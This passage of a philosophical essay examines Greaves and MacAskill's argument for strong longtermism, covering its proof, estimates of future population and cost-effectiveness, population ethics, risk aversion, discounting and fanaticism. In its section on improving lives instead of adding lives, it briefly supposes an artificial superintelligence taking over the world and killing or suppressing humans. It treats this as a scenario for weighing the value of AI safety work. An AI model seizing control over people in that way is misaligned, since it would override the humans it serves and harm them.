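In general, suppose a near-best option falls short of the best total by at most a fraction ε. Its far-future benefit is then at least (1 − ε)n − 1 times its near-future benefit. If harmful options are excluded, it also delivers at least 1 − ε − 1/n of the greatest far-future benefit. With ε = 0.1 and n = 100, these figures are 89 times and 89%. With n = 2 they are only 0.8 times and 40%, which is too weak to support the thesis, so the far-future benefit has to be many times larger.

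To see why the proof has to deal with harm separately, suppose there is another option that would do 1,000 units of good in the far future but 995 units of harm in the near future. Its total value is only 5, so the 100-unit option is still better overall. But the 100-unit option now delivers just 10% of the greatest far-future benefit, so clause (i) fails. Clause (ii) still holds because the best options do most of their good in the far future.

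Greaves and MacAskill call the removal of harmful options "innocuous" in the context of their argument. This is reasonable for their main examples, since giving money to asteroid detection does not normally hurt anyone. But it depends on their baseline, which is wasting the money. Compared with that, funding asteroid detection does not harm the people whom the money could have protected from malaria. If the money would otherwise have bought malaria nets, moving it to asteroid detection would count as a near-future harm, and the proof of clause (i) would exclude that option.

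The proof also assumes that overall value is the sum of near-future and far-future value. The rest is simple arithmetic, and the difficult question is whether BR is true. To support BR, Greaves and MacAskill need a ceiling on near-future benefits, which they base on the cost of saving lives with malaria nets, and at least one option with far-future benefits well above that ceiling. They do not need to identify the best option for the far future.

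Greaves and MacAskill gave an informal version of the proof in the 2019 paper. They argued that if the best long-run improvement is at least ten times the best short-run improvement, the best option overall must achieve at least 9/10 of the best long-run improvement. The 2021 formula gives the same result when n = 10 and ε = 0. The 2019 version also included the restriction on harmful options, but only as an assumption in brackets.

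### How the versions differ

| | 2019 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A wide class of decision situations | The most important decision situations today |
| Claim | The best option is among the few that are best for the far future | Every near-best option is near-best for the far future and does much more good there |
| Start of the far future | 100 or even 1,000 years from now | About 100 years from now |
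| Main decision-maker | A philanthropist with $10,000 | A society spending its resources |
| Expected future people | At least 10^15 | At least 10^24, with 10^18 and 10^14 as cautious alternatives |
| Main ways to affect the far future | Faster progress, extinction risk, climate change, world government, advanced AI | Extinction risk, artificial superintelligence |

The 2021 paper also has new sections on cluelessness and fanaticism. Cluelessness is the worry that we know too little about the far future for it to guide our choices. Fanaticism is the willingness to give up any sure good for a tiny enough chance of a large enough one. The earlier term "attractor state" became "persistent state", meaning a condition the world is likely to stay in for an extremely long time once it gets there.

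Greaves and colleagues still used the broader wording in their popular essay of 2021, which cites the 2019 paper and claims that long-run impact is the most important feature of our actions "in many situations". The one-line summary has changed less. Greaves and Tarsney quote it from a version dated 2023, where the wording is the same as in 2021: "impact on the far future is the most important feature of our actions today".

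The two-clause definition and the appendix proof described above come from the 2021 working paper. The thesis had already changed once between versions, so anyone citing the chapter in the 2025 Oxford volume edited by Greaves and colleagues should check the wording there.

### The thesis beside Bostrom's

Bostrom concludes that the goal should be to reduce existential risk. ASL compares far-future effects with near-future ones and does not mention existential risk, so we cannot infer from it which way of helping the far future is best.

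Suppose we can fund one of three projects. Malaria nets would do 10 units of good in the near future. A project to prevent extinction would do 100 units in the far future. A reform of political institutions would do 120 units in the far future without changing the chance of survival. BR holds with n = 12, and only the reform is within 10% of the best total. ASL is true, but if we followed maxipok we would fund the project to prevent extinction instead of the reform. If we swap the figures for the last two projects, ASL is still true and following maxipok would lead us to the best project.

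Greaves and MacAskill use existential risk in the rebuilt argument as evidence that we can affect the far future, and in the 2021 paper it provides nearly all of that evidence. They discuss asteroids, pandemics and superintelligent AI, and the disasters they have in mind would generally be existential catastrophes by Bostrom's definition. The 2019 paper had a wider range of examples, and in it they claimed that strong longtermism would hold even without efforts to prevent extinction or promote space settlement. So the published case for strong longtermism came to rely more heavily on existential risk, although the thesis itself does not depend on it.

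### The weakest points

In 2019 Greaves and MacAskill thought the most serious objection was "washing out", the possibility that the expected effects of our actions fade so quickly that near-future effects usually matter more. In 2021 they listed different points as the weakest in the case for ASL: their cost-effectiveness figures for particular projects, the treatment of cluelessness, and whether expected value is too "fanatical" a guide here.

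These doubts all concern BR, not the proof. If the cost-effectiveness figures are much too high, the best far-future benefit may not be many times the best near-future benefit. If we are clueless about the far future, we may not be able to estimate that benefit at all. Greaves and MacAskill imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the far future. These people would probably not have thought of bringing forward the scientific revolution, and might have tried to spread Christianity by force. We may be overlooking something equally important. Greaves and MacAskill reply that we can still act reasonably on the information we have, but they accept that their numerical judgements are contentious.

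The worry about fanaticism concerns how much weight to give a very small chance of an enormous benefit, so it would remain even if everyone agreed on the numbers. Greaves and MacAskill consider it one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail. They relax most of their other assumptions later in the paper, but they say their assumption about very small probabilities may be essential.

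## How large is the future, and can we affect it?

Bostrom took it for granted that some of our actions change the odds of an existential catastrophe. Greaves and MacAskill try to establish this with worked examples, since the benefit ratio holds only if money can buy far-future benefits many times larger than any it can buy in the near future. For extinction, each example rests on the same sum:

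expected future lives gained per $100 = expected number of future lives × reduction in extinction risk per $100.

They then compare the answer with the number of lives that $100 spent on malaria nets would save. For now, they assume that value is total welfare and that future lives will, on average, be well worth living.

### Six possible futures

The population figures come from Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*. Toby Newberry, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, estimated how long civilisation might last and multiplied that by the number of people who could live in each century. He includes digital minds, provided that they matter morally as much as we do. Greaves and MacAskill use six of his eleven scenarios:

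| Scenario | Duration (centuries) | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10^4 | 10^10 | 10^14 |
| Earth, digital life | 10^4 | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10^8 | 10^19 | 10^27 |
| Solar System, digital life | 10^7 | 10^23 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^11 | 10^25 | 10^36 |
| Milky Way, digital life | 10^11 | 10^34 | 10^45 |

To estimate the number of future lives on Earth, Newberry assumes that humanity lasts another million years, which is roughly how long other hominins lasted and at the low end for mammals. The United Nations projects a population of about 11 billion in 2100, and 11 billion people in each of 10,000 centuries makes 1.1 × 10^14 lives. He leaves out the danger that we destroy ourselves, although he cites estimates of between 1% and 20% for this century alone. He argues that such dangers can remove at most a million years, while a civilisation that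 made itself safe might gain hundreds of millions, but this justifies the omission only if the danger falls at some point.

The larger estimates are based on the available energy. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much power as reaches the Earth, so Newberry multiplies the Earth's population by two billion. For digital minds, he assumes each needs about as much power as a human brain (20 watts) and that 1% of the sunlight goes to running them.

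The entry of 10^25 biological humans for the Milky Way appears to be a mistake. Newberry says he multiplies the Solar System's capacity of 2 × 10^19 people by the number of stars in the galaxy, which is at least 10^11. That gives 2 × 10^30, so by his own method the entry is about a hundred thousand times too low. Greaves and MacAskill repeat the figure, but their argument does not depend on the difference.

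### From six futures to one number

The largest scenario nearly always dominates the expected number of future lives. Suppose someone is 99% confident that humanity will stay on Earth and gives the Solar System scenario the other 1%. The Earth scenario contributes about 10^14 lives to the expected total and the Solar System scenario contributes 10^25, so the scenario they think almost certain supplies about one part in a hundred billion of the total. By comparison, a 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the expected number.

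Greaves and MacAskill conclude that any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future lives is at least 10^24. Either a 0.1% chance of the Solar System scenario or a one-in-a-trillion chance of the Milky Way scenario is enough to reach that figure. They ask how surprised you would be to learn that our civilisation had spread across many solar systems, compared with winning the lottery. After that comparison, it is hard to give space settlement a probability as low as one in a trillion. But the scenarios require more than settlement, because the civilisation must also fill the available space to capacity and stay there for billions or trillions of years.

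Newberry also calculates the total for "an extremely conservative reader", who gives settling the galaxy no chance and settling the Solar System a 1 in 10,000 chance, and who expects almost no resources to go to digital minds. He reports 10^28 lives, but his stated inputs give only 10^-4 × 10^27 = 10^23. That is still enormous, though slightly below what Greaves and MacAskill regard as the reasonable minimum.

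Greaves and MacAskill sympathise somewhat with readers who dislike an argument that depends on tiny probabilities of speculative scenarios, so they repeat their calculations with two lower estimates. The "low" estimate of 10^18 comes from giving the Solar System scenario a one-in-a-billion chance. The "restricted" estimate of 10^14 comes from giving space settlement and digital minds no chance. The restricted estimate matters most for the argument because a reader can accept it without believing anything stranger than that humanity will last about as long as a typical mammal species.

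The "Doomsday Argument" gives a purely statistical reason to expect a smaller future. About 100 billion people have lived so far. If 10^14 more are on the way, we are among the first 0.1% of all the people who will ever live, which seems unlikely. Defenders of the argument infer that there will probably be far fewer people. Newberry replies that this reasoning is highly contentious, and that on one rival principle the effect cancels out exactly, because you were more likely to exist in a world with more people. Even taken at face value, the argument leaves the expected number of future people without limit. It implies that a future ten times as large is about ten times less likely, so each tenfold increase in size adds the same amount to the expected total.

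### Washing out and persistent states

The argument would fail, however large the future is, if the effects of our actions washed out over time. Suppose the expected benefit of an action halves every ten years. After a century, only about a thousandth of the total benefit is still to come, so near-term effects determine which action is best. Greaves and MacAskill accept that effects fade this way in many decisions, but deny that they do when a society chooses how to spend its money.

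Their reply relies on persistent states. Suppose the world may soon settle into one of two such states, one much better than the other. If we can make the better one more likely, the expected benefit lasts as long as the states do. We do not need to predict anything else about people in the year 100,000.

Extinction is their clearest example of a persistent state, since humanity has almost no chance of evolving again. They say humanity's survival is also persistent, because we can expect it to last a very long time. This second claim is weaker because, like Bostrom's figures, it depends on later risks being low. The benefit of avoiding extinction lasts only until the next catastrophe, and Christian Tarsney has modelled how quickly such events erode it.

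If humanity's survival lasts, even a tiny reduction in risk is worth a great deal, as Bostrom calculated. A donor also needs to know how much such a reduction costs.

### The price of a life today

Greaves and MacAskill use insecticide-treated bednets as their near-future benchmark. They say nets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the good that money can do in the near future, though they grant that some more speculative project might do better and that they have left out farm animals. They also assume that nets would save lives at the same rate however much society spent on them, which favors nets.

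The figure has changed only slightly since 2021. Their source was GiveWell, an organisation that searches for cost-effective charities. GiveWell (2021) estimated that the nets it had funded in 2020 cost an average of $4,500 per life saved, and GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, updated in September 2025, gives $5,500 for 2022–2024. These work out at 0.022 and 0.018 lives per $100. The cost depends heavily on how many children die of malaria where the nets go. In May 2026 GiveWell approved $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where child mortality from malaria is among the highest in the world. According to GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026), the grant should prevent 67,000 deaths, or one for every $4,100, which brings the figure back up to 0.024. Vitamin A supplements cost slightly less than nets per life saved, at $3,500.

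To match 0.025 lives saved per $100 on the restricted estimate, spending a billion dollars must lower the risk of extinction by about 1 in 400 million. On the main estimate of 10^24 lives, the required reduction is ten billion times smaller.

### Asteroids

NASA began the Spaceguard Survey in 1996 to find asteroids that might hit the Earth. By 2012 it had cost $71 million and had tracked, across more than 99% of the sky, all the asteroids at least 10 km wide. The remaining inputs come from Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*:

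- The chance that an asteroid of that size hits the Earth in a given century is about 1 in 1.5 million.
- If one hits, there is a 1% chance that humanity dies out.
- If we see it coming, we can lower that chance by a twentieth, by deflecting it or by preparing shelters and food.

Multiplying the three gives a reduction in extinction risk of 3.3 × 10^-10 for $71 million, or about 5 × 10^-16 per $100.

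Further spending on asteroid detection would reduce the risk much less per dollar, because the survey has already found most of the large asteroids. The remaining chance of such an impact this century is about 1 in 150 million, and Newberry guesses that $1.2 billion would be enough to find any large asteroids still undetected. Using the same 1% and one-twentieth figures, each $100 would reduce the risk by about 3 × 10^-19.

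### Pandemics

For pandemics, Greaves and MacAskill draw on a 2017 paper by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who used three methods to estimate the chance of an extinction-level pandemic within a century. The results ranged from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50. Greaves and MacAskill drop the method that gave the highest result, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie considered flawed. They take the geometric mean of the other two results, so that the higher one doesn't dominate, and get 1 in 22,000. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also estimated that spending $250 billion on healthcare systems would reduce the risk by at least 1% in relative terms. The whole sum would therefore lower the chance of such a pandemic by at least 1/22,000 × 1/100 = 4.5 × 10^-7, or about 2 × 10^-16 per $100.

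The table shows the lives gained per $100 on each estimate of the size of the future:

| Use of $100 | Cut in extinction risk | Main (10^24) | Low (10^18) | Restricted (10^14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaceguard Survey to 2012 | 5 × 10^-16 | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Further asteroid detection | 3 × 10^-19 | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Pandemic spending | 2 × 10^-16 | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |

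All three programmes easily exceed a benchmark of 0.025 on the main estimate. They also exceed it on the low estimate, though further asteroid detection is then only about eleven times as good as nets.

On the restricted estimate, further asteroid detection falls short of nets by a factor of nearly a thousand, and pandemic spending falls slightly short. Of the three, only the Spaceguard Survey does better than nets, and nobody can now choose to fund the work it did before 2012. It is also only twice as good as nets, while the benefit ratio requires "many times". Greaves and MacAskill still say that the ratio holds on this estimate, relying on their AI calculation, which gives 100 lives per $100.

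### How firm are these figures?

Whether the survey passes depends on how much it cost. Newberry warns that the figure of about $70 million may be incomplete, and puts the cost of the whole programme to date at $600 million. At that higher cost, the restricted estimate comes to $18,000 per life, or 0.0056 lives per $100, and the survey also fails. The lower figure may still be fairer for judging the survey's effect on extinction risk, since astronomers had found nearly all the largest asteroids by 2012 and most later spending went on other objects.

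The survey also protected people in the near future. An asteroid between 1 and 10 km wide would probably not end humanity, but Newberry expects it would kill about 1.9 billion people, and he puts the chance of one hitting at 1 in 5,000 per century. If the survey had the same one-in-twenty chance of preventing this harm, it saved 19,000 lives in expectation. It cost $71 million, so it saved about 0.027 lives per $100, which is as good as bed nets even without counting anyone born after the first century.

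Newberry's own estimate for further detection is much more favorable than the table's, at just under $1,800 per life, or about 0.056 lives per $100, using the Earth-only future. But he treats 1 in 150 million as the chance of extinction and assumes that more detection would remove all of it. Greaves and MacAskill treat it as the chance of an impact and keep the factors of 1% and one-twentieth, which makes their answer 2,000 times smaller. Their approach is more consistent, since Newberry applies both factors to the original survey.

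The pandemic figure is much less certain than a single entry suggests. On the restricted estimate, a risk of 1 in 600,000 would give 0.0007 lives per $100 and a risk of 1 in 50 would give 8. Greaves and MacAskill note that an ordinary average would have helped their case, and that $250 billion is at the top of the expected range of costs. Without rounding, their result is 0.018, equal to GiveWell's average for nets in 2022–2024.

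Someone who rules out space settlement and digital minds could still use a higher figure than the restricted estimate. In 2019 Greaves and MacAskill used 10^15 lives, assuming a 1% chance that humanity lasts another billion years and a population that stays at about its present size. That would raise the value of pandemic spending to about 0.18 lives per $100, seven times the benchmark. Without AI, the Earth-only case depends largely on whether a billion-year future on this planet deserves a probability of 1% or one much closer to zero.

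### Research and saving

Greaves and MacAskill say that even if no direct intervention is good enough, society could still pay for research into what would work, or put its money into a fund and wait for a better opportunity.

Research can be valuable even when every available project looks worthless. Suppose one policy would save ten lives per $100 and another would kill ten people per $100, and we have no idea which is which. Each has an expected value of zero, but a study that identified the better policy would let us save ten lives per $100. If the study cost $1 billion, had a 10% chance of success and led later governments to spend $10 billion on the right policy, it would save 100 million lives in expectation. The same billion spent on bed nets would save 250,000. This works only if the right policy exists and later governments act on the result. It also fails if our influence on the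 far future really does fade, because research can only remedy our ignorance of how to affect it.

Saving relies on compound interest. Greaves and MacAskill report that stocks and housing returned about 7% a year after inflation between 1870 and 2015, though they expect lower returns in future. They also allow for a 2% annual risk that a later government misuses the fund. With a 7% return and that risk, $100 grows in expectation to about $11,500 in a century. With a 3% return and the same risk, it grows to only about $255. Benjamin Franklin set a precedent for such long-term saving when he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia in 1790. Two centuries later, the money had grown to almost $5 million in Boston and $2.3 million in Philadelphia.

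At the higher rate, if prices and risks stayed the same, the fund could buy pandemic protection worth about 2 lives for each $100 originally put in, on the restricted estimate. That is over eighty times the benchmark. Further asteroid detection would still fall short of the benchmark. At the lower rate, pandemic protection would be worth less than twice the benchmark.

The fund could also buy malaria nets after 100 years. At today's prices and the higher return, it would save almost 3 lives for every $100 originally invested. These would count as far-future benefits, since the far future begins after about a century. Strong longtermism would then be true for a reason unrelated to persistent states. But it is doubtful that such cheap ways of saving lives will still exist, and GiveWell generally expects the cost of saving a life to rise.

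So these options help if good interventions exist but are undiscovered or too expensive today, but not if nothing can ever affect the far future at a reasonable price. Greaves and MacAskill say that to defeat the benefit ratio by appealing to intractability, a critic must show that every option has a negligible effect and that a better one will almost certainly never turn up. This overstates what the critic has to show about today's options. On the restricted estimate, pandemic spending saves about as many lives as nets do, which is not negligible but still falls far short of "many times".

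### Cluelessness

All these sums depend on our being able to tell which actions help. Even a shopping trip may change who meets whom, and so who is born centuries later, with consequences that nobody can foresee. Greaves and MacAskill reply that such effects plausibly cancel out in expectation, and that when we fund work on a particular danger, it is too pessimistic to think the work at least as likely to backfire as to succeed. But some ways of backfiring are foreseeable, and we have no reason to expect those to cancel out. Newberry avoids discussing asteroid deflection in detail, partly because a method for pushing an asteroid away from the Earth might also be used to push one towards it. If the evidence supports only a wide range of probabilities, and the project does good at one end of the range and harm at the other, we cannot say whether it is better than buying nets. The philosopher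 Andreas Mogensen, in *Maximal Cluelessness*, argues more generally that many priorities of effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their resources, conflict with reasonable assumptions about how to act under uncertainty. Greaves and MacAskill do not think any plausible range is wide enough to undermine their case, but they are less sure of this than of their claims about single probabilities.

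## Does the argument still need total utilitarianism?

Every calculation so far has added up the welfare of future people and counted each extra happy life as a gain. Greaves and MacAskill use total utilitarianism to get their numbers, but they think their conclusion holds without most of it. The only part they call "near-essential" is that welfare does not count for less because it comes later.

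### Creating people

Nearly all the value of preventing extinction comes from the lives of people who will exist only if humanity survives. On the restricted estimate of 10^14 future lives, pandemic spending saves about 0.02 lives per $100. On a person-affecting view, those future lives don't count, and only the eight billion people alive today do. The same $100 then saves 0.0000016 lives by preventing extinction, about 16,000 times fewer than bed nets do. It would also prevent smaller outbreaks, but those benefits come soon, so they don't support longtermism. Greaves and MacAskill accept that the far-future benefits of preventing extinction may beat the best near-future benefits only on controversial views in population ethics.

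Many people who see no duty to create happy lives still think we should avoid creating miserable ones. In *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, Thomas (2019) asks how to build this pair of claims, known as the Asymmetry, into a complete theory, which is difficult when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose that 99 out of every 100 future people would have good lives and one would be miserable. Judged by outcomes, the 99 good lives count for nothing and the miserable one counts against survival. But each possible person has a 99% chance of a good life, so if we judge by their prospects, there seems to be no objection to creating them. Thomas proposes principles that reduce uncertain choices to choices without uncertainty, and choices about many people to choices about one. He also considers what follows for extinction risk, which is often unclear under the usual person-affecting theories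 because they don't cover risk at all.

### Better lives instead of more lives

Beckstead tried to avoid the dispute in his 2014 post for the Global Priorities Project by granting, for the sake of argument, that creating extra people does them no good and isn't important.

Beckstead starts from a case of Parfit's in which a community can conserve or deplete its resources. Depletion makes life slightly better for two centuries and much worse for many centuries afterwards. But the policy also affects when people have children, so after a while the two futures contain different people. If the people who live after depletion have lives worth living, they are no worse off, because under conservation they would never have existed. This is the non-identity problem. On a strict person-affecting view, depletion harms nobody. Beckstead thinks conservation is obviously important anyway, whatever the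 right explanation is.

He adds a "Principle of Scale", which applies when we can ensure that the people in some position have better lives than whoever would otherwise have been in it. Doing this for N people is N times as good as doing it for one, so if conservation affects 100 times as many people, it is 100 times as important. If the future population is vast and we can improve its quality of life, doing so outweighs any short-term aim. The argument does not settle whether extinction matters.

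Beckstead admits that some philosophers would reject the principle because they think helping a person matters less when many others already exist. He admits having no argument that it holds for astronomical numbers, though he sees no compelling reason for it to fail. He also assumes that we can improve that many lives.

Greaves and MacAskill try to fill the last gap with the example of artificial superintelligence. If such a system took over the world, or a dictator used one to entrench a regime, the result might last as long as civilisation does. They expect a large future population either way, so work on AI safety would change how well people live rather than whether they exist. Even someone who expects the future to be bad on balance could support this work, because it might make the future less bad.

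### Who would the future people be?

In a takeover, the AI might kill or permanently suppress human beings, and AI systems might do almost all the work of settling the stars. If those systems have no welfare, nobody is left whose life could go better or worse, so someone with a person-affecting view would evaluate the takeover as they would any other extinction.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that leading theories of mind allow for conscious machines, and that they would plausibly matter morally at least as much as we do. They also point out that a dictator might want a very large number of human followers, a version of the example that works even if no AI system has welfare.

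Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of future lives leaves out digital minds, so an AI workforce adds nothing to it. On that estimate, they value AI safety work at 100 lives per $100, assuming that every AI catastrophe is at least as bad as extinction. A person-affecting reader who doubts machine consciousness can count only catastrophes that leave a large human population living badly. If those made up a tenth of the total and were as cheap to prevent as the others, the figure would fall to 10 lives per $100, still 400 times the figure for bed nets. Nets would do better only if the share were below one in 4,000. This comparison depends on Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of what AI safety spending achieves, and they say there is no hard quantitative evidence to guide it.

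The non-identity problem also returns, since a change in who controls the world would soon change who is born. Suppose a bad regime would contain 100 people, each with a welfare of 10, and a good regime 100 different people, each with a welfare of 90. On a narrow person-affecting view, we cannot compare two worlds with different people, so we have no reason to prefer the good regime. On a wide view, we pair each person in one world with a person in the other, and everyone in the good regime is 80 units better off than their counterpart. If the good regime had 150 people, the extra 50 would not count in its favour on this view.

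Greaves and MacAskill need a wide view here. They dismiss narrow views as implausible because those views make such worlds incomparable. That is reasonable, but it means their substitute does not satisfy everyone who rejects total utilitarianism. The substitute is stronger if life under the bad regime would be worse than no life at all, because the Asymmetry then gives us a reason to prevent it, whoever the victims would be. It is harder to defend if lives under the regime would be mediocre but worth living. The debate has continued, and the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, lists a later paper by Elliott Thornley, *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views*.

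### Risk aversion

Greaves and MacAskill say that risk aversion seems to strengthen their case, because the projects they discuss reduce the risk of catastrophe. In the same way, a cautious person pays for insurance to avoid the worst outcome. But extinction may not be the worst outcome, because humanity could survive and have a long, miserable future. Preventing extinction makes that future more likely too.

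In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) models four possible futures. One unit of value is a year of extraordinarily happy human life.

| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middling | 10^11 | Nearly 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

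A donation to a "Happy Future Fund" lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000 and raises the other three probabilities in proportion. The happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one, so its probability rises more. The expected value of the world rises by about a billion units.

Pettigrew then replaces expected value with a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak. He gives the example of a birdwatcher who can see 49 new species for certain or take a 50% chance of seeing 100. She values every species equally, so the gamble has the higher expected value, at 50, but it seems reasonable to prefer the 49. On Buchak's theory, we start from the worst outcome and add each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. If the function is p^1.5, a 50% chance gets a weight of 0.35, and the gamble is worth about 35 species.

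With the same function, the happy future gets a weight of (10^-5)^1.5, or about 3 × 10^-8, and the miserable future gets 1 − (1 − 10^-7)^1.5, or about 1.5 × 10^-7. The miserable future therefore gets nearly five times the weight of the happy one, although it is 100 times less likely. As a result, giving to the Happy Future Fund makes things worse, and giving to a "Quiet End Foundation", which works for a painless end to humanity, makes them better.

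Pettigrew does not advocate extinction. He expects many readers to conclude that something is wrong with the longtermist's theory of value, but he remains agnostic himself. The result holds whatever probability he gives to extinction, but it depends on other inputs. If the miserable future had a probability of one in a billion, the Happy Future Fund would be the better choice even with the more cautious function p^2, because the middling future would then matter more. With p^1.5, the fund also soon becomes the better choice if both charities spend some of their money on making a surviving civilisation happier.

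Pettigrew also argues that people who are not risk averse should reach the same verdict, because they are choosing on behalf of others who may be risk averse. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, traces this idea to Buchak, who holds that we should be very cautious when our choices mainly affect future people. She applied it to climate policy, and Pettigrew drew the conclusion about extinction.

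Mogensen objects that applying a cautious rule to total welfare does not respect people's attitudes to risk. Suppose two people can each have a welfare of 5 for certain, or toss a coin that gives one of them 11 and the other 0. The coin toss raises total welfare from 10 to 11 however it lands, so a rule that depends only on total welfare must favour it. But if both people weight a probability p as p^2, each values the coin toss at only 2.75 and would rather have the 5. To respect their attitudes, we have to assess each person's prospects first, and Mogensen argues that this method may fail when our choice affects who will exist.

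In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) see a similar difficulty, which is that our actions may determine whether future people are cautious or bold. Their simpler objection is that if we can lower the probability of a miserable future by a given amount, it is better, whatever our attitude to risk, to shift that probability to happy or middling futures than to extinction. They suggest working directly against dangers such as permanent totalitarianism. They doubt that extinction could happen voluntarily, so trying to hasten it might even make a miserable future more likely.

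This is a more natural conclusion for a cautious longtermist than Pettigrew's. It still gives priority to the far future, but it favours preventing terrible futures over preventing extinction as such. Risk aversion therefore supports Greaves and MacAskill's AI example more clearly than it supports asteroid detection.

Risk aversion also takes different forms. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization* separates the wish to avoid the worst outcomes from the wish to avoid having done no good oneself. The second wish gives a donor a strong reason to buy malaria nets, because a donation to asteroid detection will almost certainly make no difference. Buchak (2022), in *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving?*, finds that risk aversion can also be a good reason to split donations between charities instead of giving everything to the most promising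 one.

### Averages and equality

Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by average welfare, so it seems to give little weight to the size of the future. Suppose ten billion people have a welfare of 1, and we can either raise them all to 2 or create a trillion new people with a welfare of 1.5. Creating the new people adds far more to total welfare, but it raises the average to just under 1.5, while helping the existing people raises it to 2.

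Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that this can change once we count everyone our choice does not affect. With a background population of 10^15 whose average welfare is 0, helping the existing people gives an average of about 0.00002 and creating the trillion gives about 0.0015, so creating them is better by a factor of 75. The background is so large that newcomers barely change the number we divide by, so each one raises the average roughly in proportion to how far their welfare exceeds the background average.

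As the background grows, average utilitarianism comes to agree with a theory that adds up these differences. Tarsney and Thomas prove that many egalitarian theories similarly come to agree with theories that add up welfare but give more weight to the worse off. One egalitarian theory they examine, which gives rapidly shrinking weight to better-off people, does not become additive.

The actual background may be large enough to matter. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10^17 mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, or 5 × 10^20 vertebrates over the last 500 million years. If we weight mammals by lifespan and by the number of neurons in the cortex, the figure falls to about 10^13. They then ask how much welfare the present generation should give up to reduce existential risk. They assume ten billion people now with a welfare of 1, 10^17 future people with a welfare of 2,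 a background average of 0 and a 50% risk of catastrophe. For a cut in risk of one millionth of a percentage point, their results work out as follows:

| Background population | Share of present welfare worth giving up |
|---|---|
| None | 0.000002% |
| 10^13 | 0.004% |
| 10^20 | 20% |

In the last case, average utilitarianism agrees closely with the additive theory. With a background of 10^13, the sacrifice is 2,000 times larger than with no background, but it no longer depends on how many future people there are. If the future holds Bostrom's 10^52 lives, even all the vertebrates in history are a small background. Full agreement would then require something like a great many alien civilisations.

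Average utilitarianism can also imply that human survival would make things worse, because our descendants would lower the average if those aliens were much happier than them. An average utilitarian could avoid these results by counting only beings in the part of the universe that we can affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply that this restriction gives up the aim of making the world as a whole better. It can also lead two people with the same theory and the same information to work against each other because they live at different times.

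### Discounting the future

Economists use the term "pure time preference" for discounting welfare merely because it comes later. This is different from discounting money on the grounds that people will be richer, or discounting future lives on the grounds that humanity may not survive that long. At a pure time preference rate of 1% a year, a life 100 years from now counts for 0.37 of a life today. A life 1,000 years from now counts for about 1/21,000, and one 10,000 years from now for less than 1/10^43.

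On the restricted estimate, 10^14 people live over the next million years, or 100 million a year. Discounted at 1%, they are worth about

100 million ÷ 0.01 = 10 billion lives today.

The value of AI safety work falls from 100 lives per $100 to 0.01, which is a ten-thousandth of the original figure and less than half the figure for nets.

Greaves and MacAskill conclude that their argument fails with even a modest discount rate. They are right if humanity stays on Earth, but the argument could still hold if space settlement begins early. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that 10^19 people a century will live around the Sun, starting 1,000 years from now. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the same AI safety work is worth about 0.5 lives per $100, nearly twenty times as much as bed nets. If settlement starts 2,000 years from now instead, the figure falls to about 0.00002.

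Bostrom said in 2003 that the waste would remain enormous even with some discounting. If the 10^29 lives lost with each second of delay were 1,000 years away, a discount rate of 1% a year would still leave a loss equivalent to about 5 × 10^24 lives. But nearly all the stars in the Virgo Supercluster are more than 10,000 light years from us, so nobody from Earth could live around them for at least 10,000 years. Over that time, the same rate would reduce the loss to far less than one life. Bostrom's claim therefore holds only for rates well below 1%.

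Greaves and MacAskill defend a zero rate by citing a near-consensus among moral philosophers. Economists are more divided. In a survey of experts on discounting, 38% favoured a zero rate. Some philosophers think we may give extra weight to our contemporaries, but Greaves and MacAskill doubt that this would justify enough discounting to defeat the argument.

### What happened to each value premise

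- Creating happy people makes the world better: kept for preventing extinction. For superintelligence, Greaves and MacAskill replace it with the premise that future people's quality of life matters, whoever those people are.
- Future lives will be good on the whole: kept for extinction, dropped for superintelligence.
- Value adds up across people: weakened, since some averaging and egalitarian theories give similar answers if the background population is large enough.
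- We should be neutral about risk: dropped, although caution may favour preventing terrible futures over preventing extinction.
- Welfare counts equally whenever it occurs: kept, and stricter than Bostrom's version.

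## Does the argument rest on tiny chances of vast benefits?

In 2013 Bostrom multiplied a probability of 10^-20 by 10^50 expected lives without defending the step. Greaves and MacAskill give an example that shows why it needs a defence. You can either save 1,000 lives for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10^18). The gamble saves 10^-12 × 10^18 = one million lives in expectation, a thousand times as many as the safe option. But if you take it, you will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand people will die. Most people would think it at least permissible to save the thousand.

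Fanatical theories imply that we should take a gamble with a tiny chance of success if the possible benefit is large enough, but acceptable theories without this implication are surprisingly hard to find.

### Fifty thousand good trades

Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, explain the difficulty with a sequence of gambles. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, part of an online introduction to utilitarianism, gives a numerical example. Suppose you are about to die, and someone offers you one more year of happy life. You can swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, with immediate death if you lose. You can then keep swapping, each time multiplying the years by ten and the chance of getting them by 0.999.

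| Trades accepted | Chance of winning | Years of happy life if you win |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
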